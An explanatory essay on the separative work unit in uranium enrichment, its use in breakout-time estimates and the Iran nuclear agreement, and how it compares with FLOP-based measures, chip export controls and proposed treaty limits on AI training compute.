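# Separative work units as a model for measuring AI compute

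## What a separative work unit measures

People who want to limit advanced AI often look to uranium enrichment as a precedent, because governments already restrict it and, like training a large AI model, it takes a lot of specialised equipment. Engineers and inspectors measure enrichment in a single unit, the separative work unit (SWU). A comparable unit for computing would make limits on AI easier to specify.

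### Uranium and the cascade

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 (U-238) and about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), two isotopes, or forms of the same element with slightly different masses. Of the two, only U-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction on its own, so most uses require uranium with a higher fraction of U-235. Engineers call that fraction the assay. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium with an assay of 3–5%. Uranium above 20% counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer more than 90%. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009) describes obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, and adds that the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make uranium for bombs.

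U-235 and U-238 are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to sort them by mass. Plants work with uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. Fluorine has only one stable isotope, so any difference in weight between the molecules comes from the uranium. Inside a gas centrifuge, a tall cylinder spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more and drives the heavier U-238 molecules slightly harder towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in U-235.

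One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them into a cascade. Each stage passes its richer stream forward and its poorer stream back. Natural uranium (the feed) enters partway along the cascade, enriched uranium (the product) leaves at one end, and depleted uranium (the tails) leaves at the other.

### The formula

Let F, P and W stand for the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the tails; W is for "waste". Let xf, xp and xw be their assays, written as fractions, so that 5% is 0.05. If the plant loses no material, the total uranium and the total U-235 must both balance:

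F = P + W

F·xf = P·xp + W·xw

Together these give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (xp − xw)/(xf − xw)

The balances leave out how hard the separation is. To measure that, engineers assign a value V(x) to each kilogram of uranium at assay x, and define separative work as the total value of what comes out minus the total value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)

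V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and "value" refers to how separated the isotopes are, not to price. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises towards either extreme, so a kilogram of nearly pure U-238 also has a high value. The tails enter the formula with a plus sign because a plant that strips more U-235 out of them has done more separating.

V(x) is a pure number, so an SWU is measured in kilograms. The physicist Bernstein (2009) remarks in *SWU for U and Me* that the unit did not have the dimensions of work in any of the cases he had seen. The kilograms refer to uranium. Barzashka and Oelrich warn in *Separation Theory* that inspectors' reports usually give the mass of uranium hexafluoride, only about 68% of which is uranium, so putting those figures straight into the formula overstates the work by nearly half.

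### Why the value function has this form

Entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, was an obvious but awkward candidate for the measure needed by the scientists who worked out the theory in the early 1940s. It falls when a mixture separates, but a 1983 book by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that the same machine changes entropy a lot when it works on an even mixture and very little when either isotope is rare. A machine's rating would therefore depend on its place in the cascade.

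SIPRI's example of a machine that sends 51% of the U-235 atoms it receives into its richer stream, but only 49% of the U-238 atoms, illustrates the difficulty. From an even mixture, the machine produces streams at 51% and 49%, two percentage points apart. From natural uranium, it produces streams at about 0.740% and 0.683%, less than 0.06 of a point apart, though it is running in the same way. The gap is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the fraction of U-235 in the feed. This product is 0.25 for the even mixture and about 0.007 for natural uranium.

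Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, shows how to choose V so that this dependence disappears. Let a machine turn a fraction θ of its feed into product and the rest into tails. The value it adds is

F·[θ·V(xp) + (1 − θ)·V(xw) − V(xf)]

A single machine changes the assay only slightly, so we can expand V as a Taylor series around xf. The constant terms cancel because uranium is conserved, and the first-order terms cancel because U-235 is conserved. What remains is approximately

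½·F·θ(1 − θ)·(xp − xw)²·V''(xf)

where V'' is the second derivative of V. The physics of the centrifuge makes xp − xw proportional to xf(1 − xf). So if we set

V''(x) = 1/[x(1 − x)]²

the assay cancels, and the result depends only on the machine and how its operator runs it. Integrating twice gives the formula for V above, plus a leftover term ax + b with two arbitrary constants. The leftover can go, because the two balances guarantee that it adds nothing to any total. With a feed of 10 kilograms of uranium an hour, split in half, SIPRI's machine rates at 76 SWU a year anywhere in the cascade.

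The separative work of a plant is the sum of what its machines do, provided that the cascade never mixes streams of different assays, since mixing undoes separation already done. SIPRI calls a cascade with no such mixing "ideal". Real plants approximate it with blocks of identical stages and accept some loss. The loss can be large when a cascade does a job it was not built for. In Glaser's calculations, cascades properly connected for the purpose need 165 SWU for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium made from natural uranium. If operators instead run the product again in batches through unmodified cascades designed for reactor fuel, they discard much of the partly enriched material and need 387 SWU.

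Paul Dirac introduced the unit in an unpublished paper in 1941. According to Bernstein, the surviving part covers only mixtures in which the isotope of interest is rare, and the appendix with the general case has never been found. In 1942, Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls gave what became the standard derivation. They started from the change in entropy and divided it by x(1 − x). They explained in a footnote that a separating device does useful work only on pairs of unlike molecules, and x(1 − x) measures how common those pairs are.

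Bernstein finds this unconvincing. He objects that a centrifuge acts on individual molecules, not pairs, and complains that later authors repeated the division without explaining it. "I cannot explain what I do not understand," he writes. (*Another Dirac* (Bernstein 2010) repeats the footnote without the complaint.) He seems right about the pairs, but the formula does not depend on them. Glaser's derivation needs only the fact that a machine's effect is proportional to x(1 − x) and the requirement that its rating not depend on the assay. That requirement is a convention, chosen because it is useful to people who design cascades.

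The SWU also suits only some enrichment processes. Its derivation assumes that each machine changes the assay by a small amount, and SIPRI calls the concept "essentially meaningless" for a process that does all the enrichment in one large step. The SWU also fits chemical exchange methods badly, because their main energy use is outside the cascade. The industry kept using SWU to compare such processes, largely out of habit.

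### One kilogram at 90%

Take a plant that makes 1 kilogram of uranium at 90% from natural uranium at 0.711%, and leaves tails at 0.3%. The feed it needs is

F = (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.2 kg

so about 217.2 kilograms leave as tails. The values per kilogram are V(0.90) = 1.758 for the product, V(0.003) = 5.771 for the tails and V(0.00711) = 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass, before rounding, gives

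SWU = 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 ≈ 193

Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that 27.8 kilograms at 90% with the same tails takes 5,360 SWU, which is also 193 SWU per kilogram.

Nearly all of the answer is the difference between two large numbers, the value of the tails and the value of the feed. It therefore moves a good deal when the operator chooses a different tails assay:

| Tails assay | Natural uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Separative work |
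|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 176 kg | 227 SWU |
| 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 SWU |
| 0.4% | 288 kg | 170 SWU |

Bernstein compares the choice to squeezing oranges. If oranges are cheap, you can use more of them and leave more juice in each one, but you squeeze harder if they are expensive. Similarly, a plant with cheap uranium and expensive electricity will tend to leave more U-235 in its tails.

Enrichment companies profit from this trade-off through underfeeding, a practice described in *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. A customer delivers enough natural uranium for the tails assay in its contract, but the company runs the plant at a lower assay and keeps the uranium it saves. This is attractive when the plant has spare capacity, because centrifuges are costly to stop and restart. Western cascades typically aim for tails of about 0.2%,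 and Russian ones for 0.10%.

The feed matters even more than the tails. In Bernstein's sample figures for 95% product and 0.25% tails, a kilogram takes 232 SWU from natural uranium but only 72 SWU from 4.4% reactor fuel, because much of the separation was already done to make the fuel. So saying that weapons-grade uranium "takes 193 SWU per kilogram" means little without specifying the feed and tails.

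### Work done and capacity

An SWU is an amount of work, and the separative capacity of a machine or plant is the rate at which it does that work, in SWU per year. Barzashka and Oelrich compare the two to work and power in physics, which people confuse just as easily.

Capacity varies widely between centrifuges. Glaser estimates 2–3 SWU a year for the P-1, which has an aluminium rotor and is based on Dutch designs of the 1960s and 1970s. He estimates 40 SWU a year for the TC-12, a carbon-fibre machine of the 1990s from the European company Urenco, and 330 for the American AC100, which is about 12 metres tall. The 193 SWU in the example would thus take about 77 machine-years on P-1s at 2.5 SWU a year each, or about seven machine-months on AC100s. The work would have to be spread over a cascade, because each machine changes the assay too little to make the kilogram alone.

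A centrifuge's actual performance can also fall well short of its design rating. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026), the physicist Holdren put Iran's oldest generation of centrifuges, the P-1s, at only 0.8–1 SWU a year each.

The World Nuclear Association put world enrichment capacity in 2022 at 61.5 million SWU a year. A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year. Dividing the SWU a task needs by the available capacity gives the time it will take. Analysts use this calculation to estimate breakout time, the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

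### The same work from different machines

The formula contains only masses and assays, so the separative work for a given feed, product and tails is the same whether a centrifuge or another technology does the enrichment. The electricity bill, however, depends on the technology.

Before centrifuges took over, most enrichment used gaseous diffusion. The lighter molecules in uranium hexafluoride move about 0.4% faster on average than the heavier ones, so they are slightly more likely to pass through a barrier full of microscopic holes. A plant had to push the gas through many such barriers. SIPRI's *Enrichment processes* gives about 1,290 stages for an ideal diffusion cascade making reactor fuel at 3%, where a centrifuge plant may need 10 to 20. At each diffusion stage a compressor raised the pressure of the gas again, and the plant lost most of the energy this used as heat.

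The World Nuclear Association says diffusion used about 2,400–2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, within SIPRI's range of 2,300–3,000. The last diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, shut in 2013. Estimates for centrifuges vary more. The World Nuclear Association gives 40–50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, while Holdren reports 100–150 for modern commercial machines. Neither explains the difference, though a figure for a whole plant would be higher than one for the rotors alone. Even at Holdren's upper figure, centrifuges use about one-sixteenth of the electricity that diffusion did.

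Enriching the kilogram to 90% takes 193 SWU by either method, but a diffusion plant would have used around 480,000 kilowatt-hours and a centrifuge plant would use roughly 8,000 to 29,000. The World Nuclear Association describes the SWU as a unit that indicates "energy input", which is misleading because the energy used per SWU depends on the method. If an inspector knew only that a plant drew one megawatt all year, they could not tell whether it had done about 3,500 SWU by diffusion or, at 50 kilowatt-hours each, some 175,000 SWU with centrifuges.

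## How separative capacity is used to limit nuclear weapons

To turn separative work into a limit on weapons, governments need to know how much uranium a bomb takes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets this at 25 kilograms of contained U-235 for highly enriched uranium. The figure allows for material lost in manufacture, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

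Breakout time, the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, was the main measure used in the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers.

### Calculating breakout time

If the uranium is at 90%, one significant quantity is

25 / 0.90 ≈ 27.8 kg

Making it from natural uranium with tails at 0.3% takes 193 SWU per kilogram, so the total work is

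27.8 × 193 ≈ 5,360 SWU

The agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, put the machine's actual performance at 0.75–1 SWU a year in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written shortly before the deal. That gives a separative capacity of 3,795–5,060 SWU a year. Dividing the work by the capacity gives the time:

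5,360 / 5,060 ≈ 1.06 years

5,360 / 3,795 ≈ 1.41 years

So Iran would have needed about 13 to 17 months.

The estimated breakout time depends on assumptions that negotiators could reasonably dispute. When press reports suggested that Iran would keep about 6,500 centrifuges, Heinonen calculated a breakout time of about nine months, assuming 5,000 SWU for the bomb and 1 SWU a year for each machine. The US government was aiming for at least a year, and he wanted to know what figures it had used. A state could also save time by leaving more U-235 in its tails. At 0.4%, the work falls to about 4,730 SWU and the shortest time to 11 months, though Iran would need some 1,900 kilograms more natural uranium. Using unmodified reactor-fuel cascades would lengthen the time, since they more than double the work in Glaser's calculations.

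One reason to aim for a breakout time of a year is that, as Heinonen argued, it has to cover both detecting a violation and responding to it. He thought inspectors would notice an open breakout attempt within about two weeks at worst. If Iran tried to hide the attempt, inspectors might depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and a second set could easily add another month. Governments would then still have to agree on a response.

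### Why the agreement also capped the stockpile

Limiting centrifuges would have achieved little if Iran could start from uranium that it had already enriched. In 2021, Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute used a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin to show how much difference the feed makes. The first three figures for SWU per kilogram in the table are from that analysis, and the fourth comes from the same formula. The times assume 5,060 IR-1s at 0.8 SWU a year each, which *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) gives as the past average.

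| Assay of the feed | Uranium needed for 27.8 kg at 90% | SWU per kg of product | Total work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 8,000 kg | 170.4 | 4,730 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 760 kg | 63.3 | 1,760 SWU | 5 months |
| 19.75% | 129 kg | 17.7 | 490 SWU | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 4.4 | 122 SWU | 11 days |

*All rows assume tails at 0.4%.*

The agreement therefore capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms and its assay at 3.67%. The 300 kilograms referred to uranium hexafluoride, so the stock could contain only about 203 kilograms of uranium, roughly a quarter of the amount needed for a bomb at that assay. If Iran had used all of it and then switched to natural uranium, it would have needed about 3,940 SWU in total. At 0.8 SWU per machine per year, that would have taken almost 12 months, compared with five months if the stock had been unlimited.

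The cap on assay mattered just as much. At an assay of 19.75%, the same 203 kilograms would have been enough for one and a half bombs, and Iran could have finished the first in about six weeks.

A change at Iran's Fordow plant later showed the effect of richer feed. In December 2024, Iran began feeding 20% uranium instead of 5% into two linked cascades that were making 60% uranium. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) reports that average output rose nearly sevenfold, to 31.9 kilograms a month, although Iran had not added any centrifuges at the plant. Iran was drawing on the work it had already done to make the 20% uranium, and was using up that uranium much faster than it could replace it.

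By then Iran had long since abandoned the agreement's limits. The United States withdrew in 2018. Lincy and Milhollin record that Iran began enriching uranium above 3.67% in July 2019, exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile limit the following month, and stopped observing the limit on centrifuges in January 2020. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April.

### What the rules actually count

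Analysts discuss breakout in SWU, but the rules mostly use other units. The agreement mainly limited the number of centrifuges of a named model, the mass of uranium hexafluoride and the enrichment level.

The limit had to name the centrifuge model, because a limit on the number of machines alone would have let Iran replace them with better ones. By February 2025, IR-1s made up more than a third of Iran's installed centrifuges but, on Albright and colleagues' figures, only about 11% of its separative capacity. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, says that the limits on advanced machines in years 11–13 were meant to keep Iran's overall enrichment capacity the same. Negotiators can only trade one model against another in this way if they have a rating for each, which SWU per year provides.

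IAEA accounting is also based on mass. For enriched uranium, states report the grams of total uranium and of the U-235 it contains (plus any uranium-233, another fissile isotope). The significant quantity is 25 kilograms of U-235 if the uranium is highly enriched and 75 kilograms if it is enriched below 20%. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms of total plutonium.

The IAEA does have one unit that combines mass and assay, the "effective kilogram". For uranium at 1% or above, it is the mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of the assay:

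effective kilograms = M·x²

A kilogram at 90% therefore counts as 0.81 effective kilograms, and a kilogram at 4% as only 0.0016. A site that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram counts as a full nuclear facility. The unit gives more weight to more highly enriched material, as a regulator would want, but it is not based on the work needed to enrich it.

Export controls rely on lists of materials and equipment, so an exporter checks goods against a description or a weight and does not need to calculate separative work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear exports, keeps a "trigger list" of items that should go only to buyers who accept safeguards. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, has a similar list for reporting trade. Some entries on the Protocol's list include quantities, such as 30 tonnes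 of nuclear-grade graphite or 200 kilograms of deuterium for any one country in 12 months.

The SWU has a modest official role in inspections of enrichment plants. Under the IAEA's guidance for plant designers, inspectors have three main tasks: detecting uranium missing from the declared flow, undeclared production at normal assays, and enrichment above the declared maximum. They weigh cylinders, take samples and make unannounced visits to the cascade halls. They check that total uranium and U-235 both balance and, "in some facilities", compare the declared flows with the plant's designed separative capacity.

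This extra check can catch undeclared enrichment that the mass balances miss. If an operator secretly brings in natural uranium, enriches it, and removes both the product and the tails, the declared books still balance because they never included that uranium. But the cascades spent part of the year on undeclared work, so the declared output will account for less separative work than the plant could have done.

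This check is weak at a large plant, though. At a plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year, a 1% shortfall would be 10,000 SWU, enough to produce almost two significant quantities from natural uranium. Ordinary stoppages could easily explain a shortfall of that size, so inspectors also need the visits and samples.

The SWU has been very useful for working out where to set limits and for comparing machines, but governments have usually written the limits themselves in terms of things that inspectors can weigh or count. It is therefore a better precedent for using a unit of AI compute in analysis than for writing limits in that unit.

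### Iran's uranium at 60%

Separative capacity can be misleading on its own, because a country can have too little to fuel one large power reactor and still have plenty for weapons. Albright and colleagues put Iran's installed capacity in February 2025 at about 58,800 SWU a year, of which about 43,800 was in use. That is less than half of what a typical large power reactor needs, yet it could produce about eleven significant quantities a year from natural uranium.

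Iran's stockpile greatly reduced the work it still needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Just before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, by the Princeton professor Goldston, calculates that this took about 55,330 SWU to make, which is consistent with natural feed and tails of about 0.3%. It calculates that enriching the whole stockpile to 90% would take only 564 SWU more.

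He does not give the tails assay for that last step, but 20% reproduces his result. The two balances give

P = 440.9 × (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 251.9 kg

and leave 189.0 kilograms of tails. The values per kilogram are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.20) = 0.832 and V(0.60) = 0.081, so

SWU = 442.9 + 157.2 − 35.8 ≈ 564

Tails at 20% make sense for a state in a hurry, though they would be extremely wasteful in a commercial plant. Reducing the tails to 0.4% would raise the product to about 293 kilograms, enough for one or two more bombs, but would more than double the work, to about 1,290 SWU.

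The 251.9 kilograms contain enough U-235 for nine significant quantities, which is where Goldston's nine weapons come from. Each one needs about 62 SWU. He estimates from IAEA data that a cascade of 175 IR-6s, one of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, has a capacity of 912 SWU a year. One such cascade would therefore take

62 / 912 ≈ 0.068 years

or about 25 days per weapon. Starting from natural uranium, it would need almost six years for the first. The separative capacity is the same in both cases, so an analyst who knew only that number could be wrong by a factor of 86.

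Even 25 days may overstate how far Iran was from a weapon. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium applies to uranium enriched to 20% or more, all of which the agency classes as usable in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment. Iran's stock contained about 265 kilograms of U-235, so by this measure it already had more than ten significant quantities without any further separative work. Lincy and Milhollin write that Iran could use 60% uranium in a gun-type bomb, the simple design dropped on Hiroshima, though the weapon would be larger and heavier. They thought this unlikely because further enrichment would take so little time.

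No inspector has been able to verify the stock since the attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran had not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Iran says it cannot discuss renewed monitoring while the US president is threatening further attacks. Iran also says it will resume its safeguards obligations when conditions permit.

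The bombing may therefore have removed most of Iran's separative capacity but not the separative work stored in its uranium. One surviving cascade of 175 IR-6s would have less than 2% of the capacity installed in early 2025. At Lincy and Milhollin's figure of roughly one square metre per centrifuge, the cascade would fit in an area smaller than a tennis court.

### Undeclared centrifuges

A breakout calculation covers only the centrifuges the analyst knows about. Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to data from its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and the agency has since said it cannot restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made. Goldston considers it credible that Iran already has one or more hidden IR-6 cascades, but he offers no evidence that they exist.

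Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

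Secret enrichment was a concern long before this. The Arms Control Association reports that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb through a "sneak-out" at secret sites than by openly racing for one. Heinonen described a mixed version, in which a state makes low-enriched uranium at a declared plant and then enriches it to weapons grade at a small hidden one. This would be attractive because enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes well over half of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade, as the table above shows. A limit on declared capacity does not prevent secret enrichment unless inspectors can also account for the uranium and for newly built centrifuges.

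### From material to weapon

Breakout time ends when a state has enough enriched uranium for a bomb, usually as a gas. The state then has to convert the gas to metal, shape the metal into a core and fit the core into a working device. The IAEA estimates that turning pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into finished metal components takes one to three weeks if the state has the facilities, has tested the processes and has already built the other parts of the bomb. The Arms Control Association expects the whole process, including fitting the weapon to a missile, to take several months or longer. It also says that a state could hide this work more easily than enrichment, and would be unlikely to risk a breakout for a single untested bomb.

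The amount of uranium in a bomb is uncertain too. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb needs 16 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium if its builders have low technical skill and 5 kilograms if they have high skill. Ignoring manufacturing losses, producing 5 kilograms from natural uranium would take about 965 SWU, less than a fifth of the standard 5,360. Analysts may report different breakout times simply because they assume different amounts of uranium per bomb.

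### Plutonium and lasers

A state can also make a bomb from plutonium, which it produces by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then chemically separates from the spent fuel. This can require no uranium enrichment, since some reactors run on natural uranium. A cap on separative capacity would not stop this, so the 2015 agreement had separate provisions to block Iran from producing and separating plutonium for at least 15 years.

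New enrichment methods could create a different problem. *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (Acton, 2016) discusses Silex, an Australian process that enriches uranium with lasers. GE Hitachi, which planned to commercialise it, said a Silex plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. Acton asked whether a secret Silex plant would therefore be harder to find, and how well IAEA safeguards would work on it. Export lists and inspection routines designed for centrifuges may need rewriting for such a plant. If a future laser process did most of the enrichment in a single step, SIPRI's objection would apply as well, and a limit written in SWU would no longer have a clear meaning.

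## How AI compute is counted and how it compares with enrichment

In computing, the close counterpart to separative work is the number of arithmetic steps performed, and the close counterpart to separative capacity is the number of steps a chip can do each second.

### Training, inference and FLOP

Most current AI systems are neural networks. They turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers run through huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the output. Inference is running the finished model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the part of AI development that needs the most computing power, or compute.

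Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each one is usually an addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. For language models, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To process a token, the model does about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

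6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Inference needs only the first two operations per weight, which for this model is about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

A chip's capacity is its rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, can do up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It rarely keeps up that speed in training, because it spends part of the time waiting for data. If its utilisation, the share of the maximum rate it achieves, is 40%, then in a year it does

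989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take

10^26 / (1.25 × 10^22) = 8,000 chip-years

That could mean 8,000 chips for a year or 100,000 chips for about a month. The calculation is the same as dividing the SWU a task needs by a plant's capacity.

### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues compare AI compute with uranium in an appendix. Ore becomes a concentrate called yellowcake and then low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, raw materials become chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, governments could monitor both, and the products of both can be useful or harmful.

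Their diagram pairs chips with uranium, as the input that is hard to produce. They admit in a footnote that this is inexact, because chips do the processing and data is the material they process. They therefore liken a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This comparison is much more useful for measurement, since engineers can rate the capacity of both chips and centrifuges.

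The appendix does not mention the SWU, but the comparison extends to it easily:

| | Enrichment | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | Separative work, in SWU | Training compute, in FLOP |
| Capacity | SWU per year | Chip capacity, in FLOP/s |
| Stored result | Enriched uranium | Model weights |

The match in the first row is only partial. SWU depends only on the uranium, whereas FLOP counts the operations the machines performed. A file of weights does not record that count, so a regulator has to get it from the developer or estimate it from the training data or the chips. In this respect, FLOP is more like the electricity an enrichment plant uses than the separative work it does.

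Nuclear comparisons are common in writing on AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study deterrence or the first attempts to control the atomic bomb, and others study international agreements or the safety rules for nuclear power. Hatz searched only for works that make the comparison, so the number does not measure how many researchers find it convincing.

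Critics of comparing AI with nuclear weapons say that AI has far more uses, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do most of the development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a policy does not transfer, because it helps to know why. The SWU is worth comparing with FLOP for the same reason.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or about 800 chip-years on the figures above. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, although it can argue to the European Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk.

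California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds a revenue test, so its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53's strictest duties also apply only to developers above that revenue.

These laws use compute to pick out models that deserve attention before anyone has tested them. None of them bans training above its threshold. The laws also use a revenue test, which spares small developers the cost of complying.

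### Chip export controls

US export rules restrict chips, so they need a measure of capacity. They use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. For an H100, this is

989 × 16 = 15,824

The bit length matters because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same for both. The inventors of the SWU similarly chose a value function that cancels the effect of the assay. Analysts also express capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's rating by that of an H100.

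In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, tried to use TPP to limit computing capacity around the world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined chip controls with a new control on model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters anywhere would have needed a licence for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations. Most countries would have had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025–2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The quota resembled the cap on Iran's centrifuges, except that it limited what a country could import, not what it could make.

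The quotas were never applied, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Sales to China have a separate rule. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Chips that meet both limits still need a licence, so approval depends heavily on the officials who review applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear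 Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that the official in charge of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Controls on shipping chips do not stop a foreign company from renting chips in another country, a service similar to enriching uranium that belongs to a customer. The November 2026 rule therefore requires a licence if an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster notes that the total includes data centres linked to work as one. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

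The 12 million TPP limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold.

### A draft agreement to limit training

The fullest parallel to the Iran agreement is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both the size of training runs and the chips available for them.

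The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and a compute estimate, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The limit is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models. Like the cap on Iran's stockpile, this lower limit makes sense because much of the work has already been done and is contained in the model's weights.

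The main limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. They chose a cautious figure partly because better methods will make models trained with the same compute more capable, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. The IAEA could base its significant quantity on knowledge of how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how much compute a dangerous AI needs.

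They acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice some useful AI, that governments could abuse the monitoring powers it would give them, and that the political will for it does not exist yet. They still prefer it to a race towards superintelligence, which they think would carry a greater risk of both human extinction and authoritarian rule.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, they would need

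10^24 / (16 × 1.25 × 10^22) = 5 years

to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues calculate only two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. As with breakout time, reasonable assumptions can change the answer a good deal. Developers can also divide work among sites, so a limit on each site does not cap the total.

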